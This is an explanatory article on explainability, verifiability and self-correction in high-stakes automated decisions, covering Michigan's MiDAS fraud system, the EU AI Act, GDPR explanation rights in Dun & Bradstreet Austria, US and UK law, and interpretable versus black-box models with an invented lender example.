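# Explainability, verifiability and self-correction as requirements for high-stakes AI decisions

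## The three requirements and the decisions they apply to

Banks, benefit offices, employers and hospitals use software to decide whom to lend to, pay, interview or treat first. Clerks, examiners and doctors once made these decisions. When the software relies on artificial intelligence, regulators and buyers tend to want reasons that people can understand (explainability), records and tests that outsiders can check (verifiability), and a way for the system to find and correct its own errors (self-correction).

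These requirements matter most for high-stakes decisions, meaning decisions with a legal or similarly serious effect on a person's money, health, work, liberty or safety. Refusing a mortgage or accusing someone of benefit fraud is a high-stakes decision, but recommending a film is not. The provider is the organisation that builds the system, and the deployer is the one that uses it to make decisions. A bank that buys a scoring tool is only a deployer, while one that builds its own is also the provider. The affected person is the one the decision is about, who often never sees the system or learns that it exists.

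### Deciding and advising

A system makes a decision if its output takes effect without a person judging it first. It gives advice if a person weighs the output and is free to reach a different result. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 183 publications, distinguishes three levels of human involvement. With a human "in the loop", for example, a physician reviews the diagnoses a system suggests and chooses one. With a human "on the loop", an operator might watch an autonomous vehicle remotely and step in only in an emergency. With the human "out of the loop", nobody intervenes.

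An organisation chart won't show whether a deployer's system advises or decides. A caseworker with forty seconds per file and no access to the evidence will confirm nearly everything, so a system sold as advisory decides in practice. Following a system's advice when it is wrong is called overreliance. Less obviously, the distinction between advising and deciding can also disappear when a diligent reviewer applies the same faulty rule as the system.

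### What each requirement asks

Explainability requires a faithful answer to the question "why this result?", one that names what actually produced the decision rather than just a plausible story. If a bank tells a refused applicant that her income was too low when the real cause was a missed payment, she will understand the explanation but try to fix the wrong thing.

Verifiability means that outsiders, such as auditors, regulators, courts or the affected person's lawyer, can check a system's decisions without having to take the provider's word. To check a past decision, they need a decision log, which automatically records the inputs, system version, output and human actions for each decision. To check how the system would handle future cases, they need tests, above all of robustness, which is how far a system keeps giving correct decisions when inputs or conditions change.

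The self-correction requirement concerns whether a system catches its own errors, which involves both monitoring and repair. A monitor estimates, case by case or over time, whether the system's decisions can be relied on. Repair, which is self-correction in the strict sense, means that the system revises its own answer, either unaided or with feedback from an external source such as a test, a database or a person. A deployer can use a monitor without repair and send doubtful cases to staff.

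A system can meet one requirement without meeting the others. A faithful explanation of a bad rule does not correct the rule, and a complete log has no effect until somebody reads it.

### Michigan's fraud system

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. It searched claimants' records for discrepancies, decided which claimants had committed fraud, and collected money from those claimants. The most detailed account of how it worked is in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, an opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit that five claimants brought.

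When an employer's wage report did not match a claimant's own, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. MiDAS treated a failure to respond as intentional fraud. It did the same with certain multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant indicated that she had not meant to give false information. Fraud requires intent, which the program had no means of assessing. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the system demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment, then intercepted tax refunds, and the agency garnished wages if that did not cover the debt. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, had opted for e-mail notices and stopped reading them once her benefits ended. In May 2015, MiDAS determined that she had committed fraud because she had not responded, and assessed $7,095 in repayment and a penalty of $28,380.

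The judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on logic trees, fixed chains of if-then rules that the agency itself had written. If anything, this makes the case more instructive, because the agency could have printed out the rules and read them. A model that learns its rules from data is harder to inspect.

The notices explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, but not why it thought the claimant had lied. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that a state audit of April 2016 concluded the agency had to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Ruling awaited on class-action suit against UI Agency*, the same audit described fraud findings based on innocuous questions, such as whether someone had applied for benefits because they needed the money.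 In 2023, however, a federal appeals court pointed out in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw) that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and could appeal before the state took any money. The court held two supervisors immune from the claims without deciding whether the forms met the constitutional standard.

Outside checking also went badly. Government Technology reported that state officials refused to explain how or why the false accusations had happened. MiDAS kept a kind of log, in which the word "batch" marked each step the computer had taken on its own, but the agency's witnesses did not rely on it. One said a human examiner had made a fraud finding against the plaintiff Kristen Mendyk, although every change of stage was marked "batch" and the changes happened seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

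Evidence of the system's errors was accumulating in appeals. The backlog passed 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), drawing on the state auditor's work, reported that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld. People who appeal are not a random sample, but a 92% failure rate among them should have stopped the system. A consulting firm had advised the agency to let MiDAS recommend decisions and have examiners review them. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had argued against the fraud decision trees and that his advice "went unheeded", according to a later opinion in the same lawsuit by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The director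 switched off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after 22 months of operation, when staff alerted her that the system was finding fraud too often.

The agency then reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from that period. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the counts and percentages below; the numbers of reversals are the counts multiplied by the percentages.

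| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Reversals (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

For decisions by the computer alone, 85% is the better figure. The higher figure of 93%, which still circulates, comes from an earlier, partial review in which the state found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

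A reversal here means only that the fraud finding did not stand. In most of the reversed cases, claimants had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat.

The data can't show how much of the drop from 85% to 44% came from adding a human, because the cases that went to investigators may have differed from the rest to begin with. Even 44% is terrible, and the way the agency averaged wages may help explain it. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives an interim count of cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter and is then laid off. Averaged over 13 weeks, that is $500 a week, including the seven weeks in which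 she truthfully reported no wages. An investigator who carefully applies the averaging rule will make the same false finding of fraud as the computer.

The state set about refunding more than $20.8 million. In 2022 it also settled a class action for $20 million, Michigan Public (2022) reported.

### From guidelines to the AI Act

In Europe, the three requirements entered policy as non-binding ethical guidance. In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published guidelines for trustworthy AI. The guidelines rest on four principles, which Kowald and colleagues list as respect for human autonomy, fairness, explicability and prevention of harm. Explainability comes from the principle of explicability. Their survey places robustness and accountability, on which outside checking depends, under prevention of harm. A self-assessment checklist, also non-binding, followed in 2020.

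The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from banned practices down to uses with minimal or no risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, one reason for the law is that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes unfair treatment in hiring or public benefits hard to establish.

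Most of the duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and a system can qualify in two ways. Article 6(1) and Annex I cover AI in products that already have their own safety law, such as medical devices. Article 6(2) and Annex III list sensitive uses, including recruitment, access to education, public benefits and credit scoring. This legal category does not exactly match high-stakes decisions. Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude that its Annex III system poses no significant risk, if it documents that assessment before the system goes on the market. MiDAS might have fallen outside the Act, because the Act defines AI by a system's capacity to infer how to generate its outputs, and a tree of hand-written rules arguably lacks that capacity.

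Five articles carry most of the weight for the three requirements.

| Article | Subject | Who bears the duty | Requirement it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Automatic logging | Provider | Verifiability |
| 13 | Information for deployers | Provider | Explainability and verifiability |
| 14 | Human oversight | Provider, in the design | Catching errors |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Provider | Verifiability |
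| 86 | Explanation to the affected person | Deployer | Explainability |

Article 26 adds duties for deployers, including assigning competent people to oversee the system. None of these articles requires a system to revise its own answers. The Act relies largely on the people who oversee the system in use, and on its provider, to catch errors. Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after sale.

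The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both dates. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 12 to 15 and 26, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products. The legislators' stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were late, which would have raised the cost of complying on time. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic because they delay the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems without changing them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the Act's text.

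Under the amended Article 111(2), a system already in service before the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank that installs a scoring system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could run it for years without meeting those duties. A buyer who wants logs and robustness tests from such a system therefore has to require them in the contract.

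Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, so it applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. It may cover few systems before December 2027, though, because the classification rules it depends on do not apply until then and the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act.

### An invented lender

Credit scoring is on the Annex III list, and a small invented lender is enough to put numbers on all of this. The lender buys its scoring system from a provider, which fitted the weights to past loans. The system computes

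score = 0.5 × income (in €10,000s) − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.2 × years at current address

and approves the loan if the score is 2.0 or more. No employee looks at the application first, so the system decides. One missed payment costs an applicant as much as €16,000 of income would add, or four years at the same address.

For example, an applicant might earn €40,000, have one missed payment on file and have lived at her address for three years. Her score is 2.0 − 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.8, and the system refuses her. If the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, her true score is 2.6, which is comfortably enough for approval. An auditor with the formula and the logged inputs can recompute 1.8 in seconds and will find the arithmetic correct, because the error is in an input. Exposing it takes information from outside the system, either from the creditor's records or from the applicant,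 if someone tells her that a missed payment was the reason for the refusal.

The lender decides 100,000 applications a year. If a competent person re-examined every one with the full file and time to make enquiries, they would reverse 2%, or 2,000 a year. Some of these decisions wrongly refuse a loan and others wrongly approve one. The system is very good by Michigan's standard, but it still makes about 38 wrong decisions a week. Finding them is harder than it would have been in Michigan, because only one decision in 50 is wrong, whereas most of the Michigan findings under review were bad.

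## What an explanation must tell the person affected

In the invented lender example, the refused applicant can dispute the missed payment only if the explanation mentions it. The caseworker who takes her complaint needs more detail than she does, and an auditor who checks a sample of refusals a year later needs the means to recalculate them. A contract that requires only "explanations" lets the provider write for whichever reader is easiest to satisfy. It is safer to first identify the reader and what they have to do with the explanation.

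| Reader | Task | What the explanation must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Find a wrong input, contest the result, see what would change it | Her data as the system used them and their source, the reasons in plain words, the changes that would have reversed the result, how to object |
| Caseworker | Follow or overrule the system in this case | All of that, plus how close the case was to the threshold and which relevant facts the system never considered |
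| Auditor | Recompute the decision and compare it with others | Exact inputs, formula or model version, weights, thresholds, comparable decisions |

In the leading European case, a customer wanted to know why she had been refused a phone contract, but the court-appointed expert drew up a list of the information an auditor would need.

### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, identified in the case as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments. The Court of Justice of the EU describes the dispute that followed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

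CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used, must provide this information. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose it. The company went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. Dun & Bradstreet had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". The judges found that nobody could understand from this how the company had arrived at the score.

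The 2019 decision became final, but CK still got no explanation. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused, saying the company had already told her enough, although the company had added nothing since the decision. CK sued again. Vienna's Administrative Court then saw clear signs that the information she had received contradicted the profile behind the original refusal, because the information showed very good credit standing while the profile treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. If that is right, a clearer version of the same explanation would only have misled her more.

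The scoring company owed CK an explanation even though the phone company had turned her down. The Court of Justice settled this point in December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding*, case C-634/21, which concerned a German credit agency whose score had led a bank to refuse a loan. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Without that ruling, an agency could avoid explaining a score by saying that the lender made the decision, and the lender could respond that the agency calculated the score. The Court had suspended CK's case to wait for *SCHUFA*. Afterwards, the Vienna judges did not withdraw their questions because *SCHUFA* had not settled what an explanation must contain.

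### The expert's list and the Court's test

The Vienna court had asked its expert what Dun & Bradstreet would have to disclose at a minimum. The expert listed:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

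The intervals matter because scoring systems often group values into bands. If everyone with three to five years at an address gets the same points, a fourth year there makes no difference. The expert also wanted the scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the rule she had been shown was the real one.

The Court of Justice set a different test, under which the controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. The Court reached this test partly by comparing language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese words for "meaningful" stress usefulness, the Spanish and Polish words stress importance, and the English and German words can also mean easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings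 as complementary.

The Court gave more weight to the purpose of the right. Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets a person subject to a fully automated decision obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result. These rights are of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for the decision. The Court therefore recognised "a genuine right to an explanation". This settled an old doubt about whether such a right existed, which arose because the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble.

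Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets the test, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The invented lender's formula has only three terms, so a patient applicant who received it could put in her own figures, get 2.6 instead of 1.8, and conclude that something was wrong, though not what. If the formula had a few dozen factors divided into bands, hardly anyone could do this. A full account of every step would include the missed payment, perhaps on page 30, without marking it as the deciding factor. The Court added that a controller can't escape the duty by pointing to the complexity of its system.

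As a possible alternative, the Court suggested telling the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. The suggestion is weaker than some summaries make it sound: the Court said that the Vienna judges "could" find such information sufficient in a case like CK's, and it left the finding to them. The invented lender shows why a requirement shouldn't stop there. The applicant fell short by 0.2 points, and any one of three changes would have been enough:

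| Single change | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 2.6 | Approved |
| Income of €44,000 instead of €40,000 | 2.0 | Approved |
| Four years at the address instead of three | 2.0 | Approved |

A notice that mentioned only her income would be true and meet a loosely written requirement for counterfactuals. But it would lead her to ask for a raise instead of correcting her file, which lists someone else's missed payment.

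She also needs to see the data, and EU law provides for this separately. The right to check that one's data are correct comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), not from point (h) on the logic involved. A provider could therefore explain the logic without disclosing the inputs and still claim to meet point (h). The requirement should cover the logic, the data and how the data were used. In its judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU stresses that the person must understand which of her data the system used, and its press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used".

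The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be broad enough for CK to determine whether the decision was really based on it. The Court required the controller to explain what it actually applied, including why the profile behind the refusal differed from the result it had given her. It did not go as far as giving her a right to the formula or to other people's scores as proof. Someone who suspects that an explanation is false has to turn to an authority or a court with the power to investigate it. The expert's list is therefore still useful as a first draft of what a deployer should be able to show an auditor, though it would make a poor letter to a customer.

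### Trade secrets

The Austrian law that applied to CK's request excluded, as a rule, access to personal data where access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR precludes such a provision, because a member state can't fix in advance the result of a balancing exercise that depends on the individual case. A controller that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and determines how much the person may see. Protecting secrets can limit what the person is told, but it should not result in a refusal to provide any information.

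When a deployer buys its system, the contract with the provider may prevent it from disclosing how the system works. A bank can't give a judge a formula that the provider has never shown it. The contract should require the provider to give such material to a court or authority within a stated time, and it should rule out secrecy as a reason for omitting the applicant's own data from her notice.

Counterfactuals reveal part of a lender's formula. If the lender's notice lists €4,000 more income and one more year at the address as alternatives, the applicant can infer that the lender treats a year at an address as worth €4,000 of income. If the notice also includes the scores, she can recover the whole formula, assuming it is a simple sum. The missed payment lowers her score by 2.6 − 1.8 = 0.8 points, and the remaining 0.2 points correspond to one year or to €4,000. A lender that wants to protect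 its weights can omit the scores without withholding anything the applicant needs.

### Duties in the AI Act, the United States and Britain

The GDPR's right attaches to decisions that software makes alone. Other laws cover different decisions and require different content.

| Law | Decisions covered | Who explains | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Fully automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Controller, sometimes a scoring agency | Procedure and principles actually applied |
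| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on the output of most Annex III high-risk systems, even if a person decides | Deployer | Role of the AI system and main elements of the decision |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit and other adverse credit decisions, by person or machine | Creditor | Specific principal reasons |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Controller | Information about the decision, a human review, a chance to contest |

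Article 86 of the AI Act is most useful where a caseworker signs off on what the system proposes. The GDPR's right may not cover such a decision, but Article 86 does if the person considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR remains the main source for a fully automated refusal. The phrase "main elements of the decision" is also less detailed than the Court's test. It doesn't expressly require the input values or any account of what would have changed the result, so a buyer who wants these should write them into the contract. Which systems count as high-risk may stay unclear for some time. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* puts the deadline for the European Commission's guidelines on classification in August 2027, a few months before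 the high-risk rules for Annex III uses begin to apply.

In the United States, the duty to give reasons for refusing credit long predates the current wave of AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require the creditor to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator for consumer lending, applied this to complex algorithms. Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) explains the bureau's position that a creditor may break the law by using a model so complex that the creditor can't state why it refused someone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that the bureau would not accept a generic statement that the consumer fell short of the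 lender's own standards.

The CFPB withdrew that guidance, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), on 12 May 2025, as one of 67 guidance documents. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, part of the bureau's reasoning was that it should reissue even lawful guidance only if this was necessary to reduce compliance burdens. In a further circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), the bureau said that lenders using AI can't choose the closest reason from the checklist on its sample forms if that reason doesn't accurately describe the real one. Neither circular created the duty to give specific reasons, so a withdrawal gives no defence to a lender whose model can't produce them, though the regulator may be less willing to enforce the duty.

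American law strictly requires creditors to name a reason but requires little explanation of it. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a creditor may write "length of residence" without saying whether the period was too short or by how much. The invented lender could probably just write "missed payment". A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a credit report to name the agency that supplied it, and the applicant can then get a free copy and dispute the entry. An American applicant could find the stranger's missed payment this way, but she would have to request the report first.

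The GDPR's rules on automated decisions may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, listed as COM(2025) 837 in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. They are separate from the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on fully automated decisions and reduce what controllers must tell people. By March 2026 a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change to Article 22, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the digital rights network EDRi.

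The member states agreed their common position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations on the final text cannot start until the European Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The amendments were still a proposal in mid-November, when *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) covered a European Trade Union Institute study. According to the study, the amendments would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers have used GDPR access requests to defend their rights. Loosening Article 22 would not in itself abolish the duty to explain, but it would probably increase the number of decisions that need explaining, so the proposed cuts to information duties deserve the closest attention.

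In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that stricter rules remain for sensitive categories of data such as health. According to Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, the safeguards in Article 22C include giving the person information about the decision and letting her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. How much information is enough depends partly on guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, which consulted on a draft until 29 May 2026, according to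 Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. British courts may take *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account but don't have to follow it. A lender that serves both Britain and the EU would do well to write one notice to the EU standard.

### An acceptance test for notices

A buyer or auditor can check a notice by asking whether the person can use it alone to find a wrong input, contest the result, and see what would change it. This test is stricter than the laws above, which often let an organisation hold information back until someone asks. CK asked, and courts were still discussing what she should receive more than five years after she had won a final decision.

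Here is a notice that the invented lender might send:

> Thank you for your application. Our automated system assessed your income, payment history and residential stability using a proven statistical model, and gave appropriate weight to each. Unfortunately, your score did not reach the required minimum. You can contact customer service with any questions.

The letter fails on all three counts. The applicant learns which categories the system considered but not what it had recorded under each. She believes her payment history is spotless, so she has no reason to suspect a problem there. She can call customer service, but she has nothing specific to dispute and no assurance that whoever answers can reverse the decision. She can't tell how far she fell short or what would have helped. The letter would probably also break American law, because a score below the minimum is not a specific reason.

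A better notice is not much longer:

> We have refused your loan application. A computer made this decision and no employee reviewed it. It used your income of €40,000 a year and your three years at your current address, both from your application, and one missed payment in May, reported by Nordtel (account ending 4417). Without the missed payment, we would have approved the loan. Even with it, we would have approved the loan if your income had been at least €44,000, or if you had lived at your address for at least four years. If a fact is wrong, or you disagree with the decision for another reason, you can reply to this letter within 30 days. A loan officer with the power to reverse the decision will review your case and answer within 14 days. If the missed payment is not yours, a letter from Nordtel would help.

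The applicant has never had a Nordtel account, so she spots the error when she reads the second paragraph. She learns from the third that this error decided her case, and from the fourth who can correct it and what evidence to send. An applicant who really had missed the payment would learn that another year at the same address would have been enough. She should not treat this as a promise, because the lender may change its formula before the year is up.

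A buyer can run the test before signing a contract. The provider enters a made-up case with one wrong input and generates the notice. The buyer then gives the notice and the applicant's true circumstances to someone outside the project. If that reader can't find the error in a few minutes, the notice isn't ready. The test won't reveal an input that the system used but the notice left out. If the lender's formula also used postcode, for example, the second letter would read just as well, and the applicant couldn't tell that anything was missing.

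## Choosing a method for producing explanations

The lender's better notice was easy to write because its formula has only three terms, so anyone can see how much the missed payment lowered the score. Many providers sell models that are harder to explain. Gradient-boosted trees, a common choice for credit scoring, add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and nobody can tell the reason for a decision from the total. The buyer therefore has to choose before the provider builds anything. It can insist on an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation, or it can accept a complex model and have a separate method compute explanations afterwards.

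### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued for using interpretable models instead of explaining black-box ones. She was mainly concerned with explanations from a second, simpler model that imitates the complex one. The imitation can't be perfect, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. If the two models agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and someone given a single explanation can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

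Two models can also reach the same result for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to imitate COMPAS, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of a tool that doesn't.

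COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin reports that it is about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida, as three rules found by the learning algorithm CORELS. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Using fewer inputs also makes typing errors less likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-item questionnaires will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% of three-item ones.

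Rudin hypothesizes that such a simple model can predict as well as a complex one because a finite dataset usually allows many different models that predict about equally well, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one. Her evidence from lending is a 2018 competition on credit data from the scoring company FICO. Entrants had to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models predicted just as well, and one of them, an additive model, won a prize. An additive model sums one contribution per input, so one chart per input shows the entire model. The invented lender's formula is additive too, though in general each contribution can follow a curve instead of a straight line.

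Rudin's objection is weaker against methods that don't imitate the original model. A counterfactual explanation makes a claim about the original model itself, and anyone who can run that model on the changed inputs can check it. Some models are black boxes only because their owners keep them secret. Rudin notes that COMPAS, judging by its documentation, would be interpretable if its owner published it. The buyer of such a model needs a disclosure clause more than an explanation method.

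### What simplicity costs in accuracy

Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters for images and speech. A pixel, unlike an income figure, means nothing by itself, so the model first has to construct useful features, which deep neural networks do well. Free text poses a similar problem. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (*Beyond Explainability*, 2025) argue that where explanation is technically or economically infeasible, regulators should rely on validation, meaning tests of whether the outputs are reliable and consistent. They also warn that validation must not become an excuse for opacity. Relying on validation is sensible for a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, but it is less useful to the patient, because she can't learn from a 95% accuracy rate whether the tool is right in her case.

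Developers of medical imaging systems often try to explain results with heat maps that mark the parts of an image that influenced them. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) lists several such techniques, including saliency maps and Grad-CAM. Rudin shows a photo of a dog for which the map supporting "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map supporting "transverse flute". The map shows which areas influenced the result, but not how. It can still expose a crude mistake. One network that read chest x-rays was using the word "portable" in the image, which describes the x-ray machine, and a map that highlighted the lettering would reveal this. Rudin prefers networks that compare parts of a new image with stored parts of training images, such as the throat of a particular sparrow, and base their result on these similarities. She reports that they came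 close to the accuracy of the ordinary networks they were derived from.

Decisions about credit and benefits mostly rest on tables of figures and categories, where the loss is smaller. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, ran a wide range of methods on four collections of classification datasets, 386 in all. These are the average accuracies of four of them, in per cent:

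| Model | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2, a pretrained model for tables | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| CatBoost, boosted trees | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| EBM, an additive model with curves | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression, a weighted sum | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

When the collections are weighted by size, the additive model trails boosted trees by about 1.1 percentage points and TabICLv2 by about 3.5. Rudin's claim therefore holds fairly well for the complex models that were standard when she wrote, but less well for the newest ones. A plain weighted sum does much worse than either. For a lender with 100,000 applications a year, each percentage point is 1,000 predictions, a noticeable difference. However, the study capped training sets at 1,600 rows, so the gap could be different for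 a bank with many more past loans.

Eisenberg and colleagues also propose a method that trails TabICLv2 by only 1.1 points. They call it interpretable by design because a short linear formula produces each prediction. But each case gets a different formula, and TabICLv2 both supplies the targets for fitting it and chooses the similar past cases. They acknowledge that an input with zero weight in the formula may still have influenced the result through these steps. An auditor who wants to follow the whole calculation should not accept the method as an interpretable model.

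An average across datasets can hide large differences in how much worse a simple model performs. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets by macro F1, which averages performance over the classes (1 is perfect). Logistic regression scores 0.701 against 0.716 for boosted trees on one dataset, but 0.358 against 0.974 on another. A decision tree reaches 0.932 on the second dataset, so logistic regression did badly there more because it is linear than because it is simple.

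Other comparisons find no general winner. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more inputs, but the advantage shrank over time. After allowing for the recorded characteristics of the data, between 76% and 97% of the remaining variation lay between papers, depending on the performance measure. Results seem to depend heavily on how a given team prepares data and tunes models, which matters to a buyer because a provider's brochure presents the results of one team with a product to sell.

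The buyer should therefore ask for a comparison on its own data. Rudin proposes that anyone introducing a black box be required to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, and this works well as a contract clause. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with the simplest models, moving on to additive ones, and measuring the gain at each step. The provider should try several interpretable methods, because Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, found no stable ranking among seven of them on 79 classification datasets. The methods that search for very short models took much longer to train. A lender knows the outcomes only of loans it granted, so the comparison can't show which model better judges the applicants it turned away.

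### Attributing a score to its inputs

A buyer who accepts a complex model often receives feature attributions, which list how much each input raised or lowered the model's output from a stated baseline. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used way of computing them. SHAP relies on Shapley values, which game theorists devised to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players.

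The method starts from the baseline score, replaces the baseline values with the applicant's own one input at a time, and records how far each replacement moves the score. The size of a step can depend on the order, so the method averages over all orders. Input i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest come from the baseline. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With three inputs, this share is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one, and 1/3 for the set of two. The attributions add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the baseline score.

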